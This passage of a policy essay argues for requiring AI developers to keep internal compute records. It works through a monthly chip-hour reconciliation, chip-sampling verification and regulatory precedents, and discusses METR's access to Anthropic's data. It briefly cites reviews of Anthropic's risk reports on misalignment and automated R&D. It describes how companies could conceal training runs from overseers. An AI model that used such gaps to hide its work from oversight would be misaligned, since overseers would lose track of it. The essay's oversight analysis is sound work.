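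Divisions inside a company check each other to some extent. Cloud sales staff lose business when researchers take more chips than planned, and accountants have to assign the cost to someone, so either group might notice a large run missing from the records. But senior management can settle any dispute that follows privately, which it can't do when the other party is an independent company with its own auditors and lawyers.

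Heim and colleagues warned that a second record is also less reassuring when the two companies are close partners. A provider that owns a large stake in a laboratory shares some of its interests, so renting doesn't fully solve the problem.

### The case for internal records, and the objections

Internal records can be better evidence than a cloud company's customer records in other respects. They can include the code, the dataset and the training progress, which a provider has usually promised customers not to inspect. They can also exist before the run starts. So can a large customer's contract, but it mainly states the number of chips, while an internal proposal might describe the planned model.

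Companies also need many of these records for their own work, as Google did with Borg's. Altering the records to mislead a regulator would also mislead the company's own engineers, unless the company kept two versions.

Regulators would still need records to check what developers report, even though the government already knows who the large developers are and could ask Google how much compute went into Gemini. Asking would be a sensible start, and the European Union already requires developers to document the figure. But a company can't produce logs that it has deleted, so a duty to keep records would support the duty to report, much as receipts support a tax return.

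Another objection is that companies designed their categories for budgeting, so one project code can cover very different kinds of work. Epoch AI's difficulty with DeepMind suggests that the boundary between frontier AI and other work is unclear even in principle, because the same research may improve both a frontier model and ordinary search. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by asking about training runs instead of departments, because a run has a start, an end and a set of chips however the company budgets for it.

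Recording runs would also help when a company reorganises, as Alphabet has several times, because each run would keep the same code.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. A competitor that knew the size and timing of a run might learn something about the method. This is a strong argument against publishing the records, but tax inspectors and bank examiners routinely read commercial secrets, so it is a weak argument against showing the records to a regulator. The records could still leak or be stolen, but a regulator can reduce that risk by reading the detailed logs at the company instead of taking copies.

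The hardest objection to answer is that regulation changes the records. Once managers know an official will read their approvals, they may write less down or have lawyers draft every sentence. Companies may also report too much to protect themselves. US banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could examine closely.

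The number of chips a job held is harder to misstate than the job's written purpose, which a company can easily adapt to its audience. The scheduler needs the chip count to run the cluster, and the count has to be consistent with those of every other job. A regulator should therefore rely most on counts and treat written descriptions as claims to check.

### Accounting for a month of chip-hours

Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s reports on a 30-day month. Over those 720 hours, it had 72 million chip-hours available. The table gives an invented breakdown of those chip-hours and shows how many FLOP each category could have contributed if all of its chips had worked at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

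| Use | Chip-hours | Possible FLOP | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customers | 38 million | 5.4 × 10^25 | Bills, which the customers also have |
| The company's products | 16 million | 2.3 × 10^25 | Its own logs |
| Research | 12 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | Its own logs and approvals |
| Idle time and repairs | 4 million | None, if the label is right | Hardware monitoring |
| Unexplained | 2 million | 2.8 × 10^24 | None |
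| Total | 72 million | 1.0 × 10^26, if every chip worked all month | Number of chips × 720 hours |

The unexplained amount comes from the same formula as before:

2,000,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The gap is under 3% of 10^26 FLOP and a little over a quarter of the European threshold. It could have an ordinary cause, such as new machines that engineers were still testing or jobs charged to a closed account. The regulator should still ask about it and keep a running total. Gaps of this size in four consecutive months would add up to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a run above the European threshold. At that rate, the total would take almost three years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

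The 12 million research hours deserve more attention than the 2 million unlabelled ones. If all 12 million went into one model, it would have passed the European threshold within the month and would reach 10^26 in about six months. The reconciliation shows that these hours exist, but not whether they went into one model or 500 small experiments. Some training could also be hidden in the product hours, for instance if a model serving users also produced synthetic data.

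Still, the exercise lets the regulator concentrate on the 34 million hours for which the company's own records are the main evidence. Customers received bills for the other hours, more than half the total, and can help confirm them.

It can also test the total against evidence from outside:

- **Chip purchases.** Nvidia knows how many GPUs it sold, and the manufacturers of Google's TPUs know how many they delivered. If suppliers' records showed 130,000 chips, another 21.6 million chip-hours would need an explanation.
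- **Electricity.** On Epoch AI's figures, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts including its share of the server and nearby equipment. At full load, 100,000 of them would use about 105 gigawatt-hours in the month, before cooling.
- **Audited ledgers.** The accounts should include the purchase and depreciation of every chip. An auditor can compare that list with the machines in the building.

Each of these is much better at finding missing chips than missing hours. An extra 30,000 chips at full load would add about 31 gigawatt-hours to the electricity bill, which would be hard to overlook. The 2 million unexplained hours would account for only about 3 gigawatt-hours, and a hot month could change the cooling load by as much. Idle chips also use less power than busy ones, so even an exact electricity reading can't be converted directly into chip-hours.

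None of this evidence shows what the computation was for. The same monthly electricity total could come from pre-training a new model, testing an old one or running a customer's weather forecasts. To tell these apart, a regulator needs the job logs, the approvals or some way to check the computation itself.

### Checking the computation

Researchers working on international agreements have studied that last possibility, because rival governments can't rely on each other's paperwork. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method in several steps:

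1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips and read the saved records.
4. They check that each record belongs to a declared run, partly by repeating short stretches of the training.

Governments would also have to track chip sales, so that inspectors could draw the sample from all the chips a developer had.

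The method is attractive because a fairly small sample can reveal a large undeclared run. If the 2 million unexplained hours came from the same chips running all month, there would be about 2,800 of them, or 2.8% of the total. A random sample of 100 chips would have a 94% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 200 would have a chance above 99%. These figures assume that the chips' own records are trustworthy, which would require new security features.

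*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, so that verification wouldn't depend on any one of them. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The technical approaches still need considerable research and testing. Dean and Larsen's 2026 proposal, by contrast, starts from the company's own job log.

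A national regulator has an easier task than the one Shavit or Baker and colleagues address, because it can enter a building, question employees under oath and punish a company for lying. It could therefore start with ordinary logs and a physical count of chips, and add the researchers' technical checks as they mature. Unlike paperwork, a reliable record from the chip would come from outside the company's chain of command, so it could partly replace the second party that internal records lack.

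### How other regulators handle the problem

Nuclear inspectors use a calculation much like the reconciliation above. A plant's operator records how much material it had at the start of a period, adds deliveries and subtracts shipments, then measures what is left. The difference between the books and the measurement is called material unaccounted for. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency examine the books and take their own measurements.

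In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had a shortfall of 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3% of what it had separated since 1977. Officials blamed calculation errors and losses to waste, and later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so even a small percentage error at a large plant matters. The invented company's gap is also about 3% of its total, but it is less than 3% of the compute needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run, so chip accounting can tolerate much cruder measurement than plutonium accounting.

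Chip-hours also have the disadvantage that they can't be measured again later, as plutonium can. An inspector can still find the chips, but only records show how they were used last month.

Telecoms regulation is the closest precedent for regulating a company that supplies itself. A telephone company may own the network, sell access to rivals and also use it for its own retail service. If such a company has significant market power, European Union law lets regulators require it to keep separate accounts and reveal the internal prices its retail business pays. The accounts then treat the retail business much as they would a customer. In Britain, BT publishes audited regulatory accounts for this reason.

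A regulator could likewise require a hyperscaler's research division to record every chip-hour as if it had rented the chips. The resulting internal invoice would be complete but not independent, because one company would still record both sides of the transaction. Telecoms accounts also involve long disputes over how to divide the cost of shared cables and buildings. Chip-hours avoid most of these disputes because two jobs rarely use the same accelerator at once.

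Bank examination goes further into daily operations. US examiners can read a bank's books and question its staff, and some work full time at the largest banks. They keep most of what they learn confidential. Nearly every loan and deposit also involves someone outside the bank who can confirm it, an advantage that an AI regulator would lack.

Even with access to records, regulators may not act on what they find. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

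### METR inside Anthropic

The best recent test of outside access to a developer's internal records took place at Anthropic. Anthropic is not a hyperscaler and rents most of its chips, but METR's staff read the company's own data rather than its suppliers' bills. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

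METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. A cloud company's bills would probably not have been enough to rule that out, because they don't reliably separate training from other work.

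The team could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two but considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

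METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was not clearly false, yet someone who saw the underlying figures formed a noticeably different view. This is the best argument against having regulators simply ask companies instead of inspecting their records.

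The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR still kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them.

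That was an improvement on an earlier arrangement, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions in that case.

Anthropic's change to the later assessment matters more for compute records. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making its models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Compute allocation is one of the three measures that Anthropic has chosen to publish and wants outside evaluators to monitor. Anthropic may have dropped the check for practical reasons, but a regulator with a legal right to the records could insist on finishing it, which an invited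 evaluator can't do.

Gyges (2026) made a similar argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September before METR released its findings. Gyges answers with a flat no, saying that METR has too few staff, social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR disclosed that one member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models.

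Gyges is right about authority. METR showed more independence than one might have expected, publishing an unwelcome finding while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could lose it future access, and another evaluator might keep quiet.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed giving outside evaluators a basis in law. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving them employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison was generous at that stage, because bank supervisors answer to the state and a bank can't remove them. By 15 October, METR had begun to receive the new access, and Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

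In November Amodei set out principles for a law that would require such evaluators at frontier developers and let the government block risky training. The law would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Officials could hardly use those powers without internal records. They would need to see a proposal before the run started, know which model was helping with the research, and tell whether a paused run had stopped.

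Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's standards for itself far too low.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's December article *AI leaders beg*. The term usually means that companies have shaped regulation to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation drew this accusation.

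The charge that regulation favors established companies is strongest against the power to block training. A 90-day delay would hurt a start-up with no other income much more than a company that already sells a leading model. Established companies would also have more contact with, and influence over, the officials who decide what counts as risky.

This objection is much weaker against a duty to keep records. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule, since abandoned, to affect few companies and take little of their time. Only companies with very large clusters would have much to record, and they already run the software that counts their chip-hours. Lawmakers could also adopt such a duty without giving anyone the power to stop a run.

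### What a workable duty would specify

A record-keeping duty should start well below the compute threshold for other obligations, because a project's total compute can vary severalfold depending on what is counted. If safety duties began at 10^26 FLOP, a company might have to keep full records for any run planned to exceed 10^25 FLOP. It would also need to keep records for any series of smaller jobs that together exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

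For everything else, monthly totals would be enough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the leading AI laboratories, including those within Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A regulator that demanded full details of every job would receive mostly irrelevant details.

| Record | Fields for a large run | Problem they address |
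|---|---|---|
| Allocation decision | Chip type and number, location, dates, who granted them, later changes | Reveals the plan before the run |
| Approval | A permanent run code, purpose, planned total compute, safety review, name of the approver | Connects the chips to a responsible person |
| Job log | Run code, chips held, start and end, numerical precision, checkpoints loaded and saved, whether outputs went into training | Shows which jobs contributed to which model |
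| Ledger entry | Run code, chip-hours, internal price, account charged, person who submitted the job | Makes costs convertible, and identifies pooled credits |
| Monthly reconciliation | All chip-hours by use, with the unexplained remainder | Shows whether other records are complete |

The company should keep these records for five years, as long as US banks must keep most of their anti-money-laundering records. The five years should start when the company stops using the last model built on the run, because developers often reuse a pre-trained model. The records would need little storage. A million jobs a month at 10 kilobytes each would add 10 gigabytes a month. Checkpoints are much larger, at about 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, so the company might keep only a few from each run.

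The regulator would receive a brief notice before each large run and the reconciliation every quarter. It could read the detailed logs at the company's offices whenever it had questions, without first opening an investigation. It would rarely need the weights or the training data. The company would have no right to cancel a check halfway through.

An outside auditor should follow the records in both directions. Tracing a finished model back to the chips shows whether the records support the declared compute. Tracing randomly chosen chips forward to the runs they were used for can find runs that nobody declared, which the first check would miss. The auditor would also compare the number of chips with suppliers' deliveries and electricity use. The company could pay for the audit, but it should need the regulator's consent to dismiss the auditor.

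Companies should be allowed to redact records released to the public, but the regulator should see the unredacted versions. The regulator could publish broad ranges, such as whether a run used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and officials who leaked details would face penalties. The regulator should also not keep every developer's logs in one central store, which would be an obvious target for spies.

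The company could keep the logs and send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of them each month. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but an inspector who read the logs two years later could recalculate the code and compare the two. A match would show that nobody had changed the logs since the company sent the fingerprint, but not that the logs were originally accurate.
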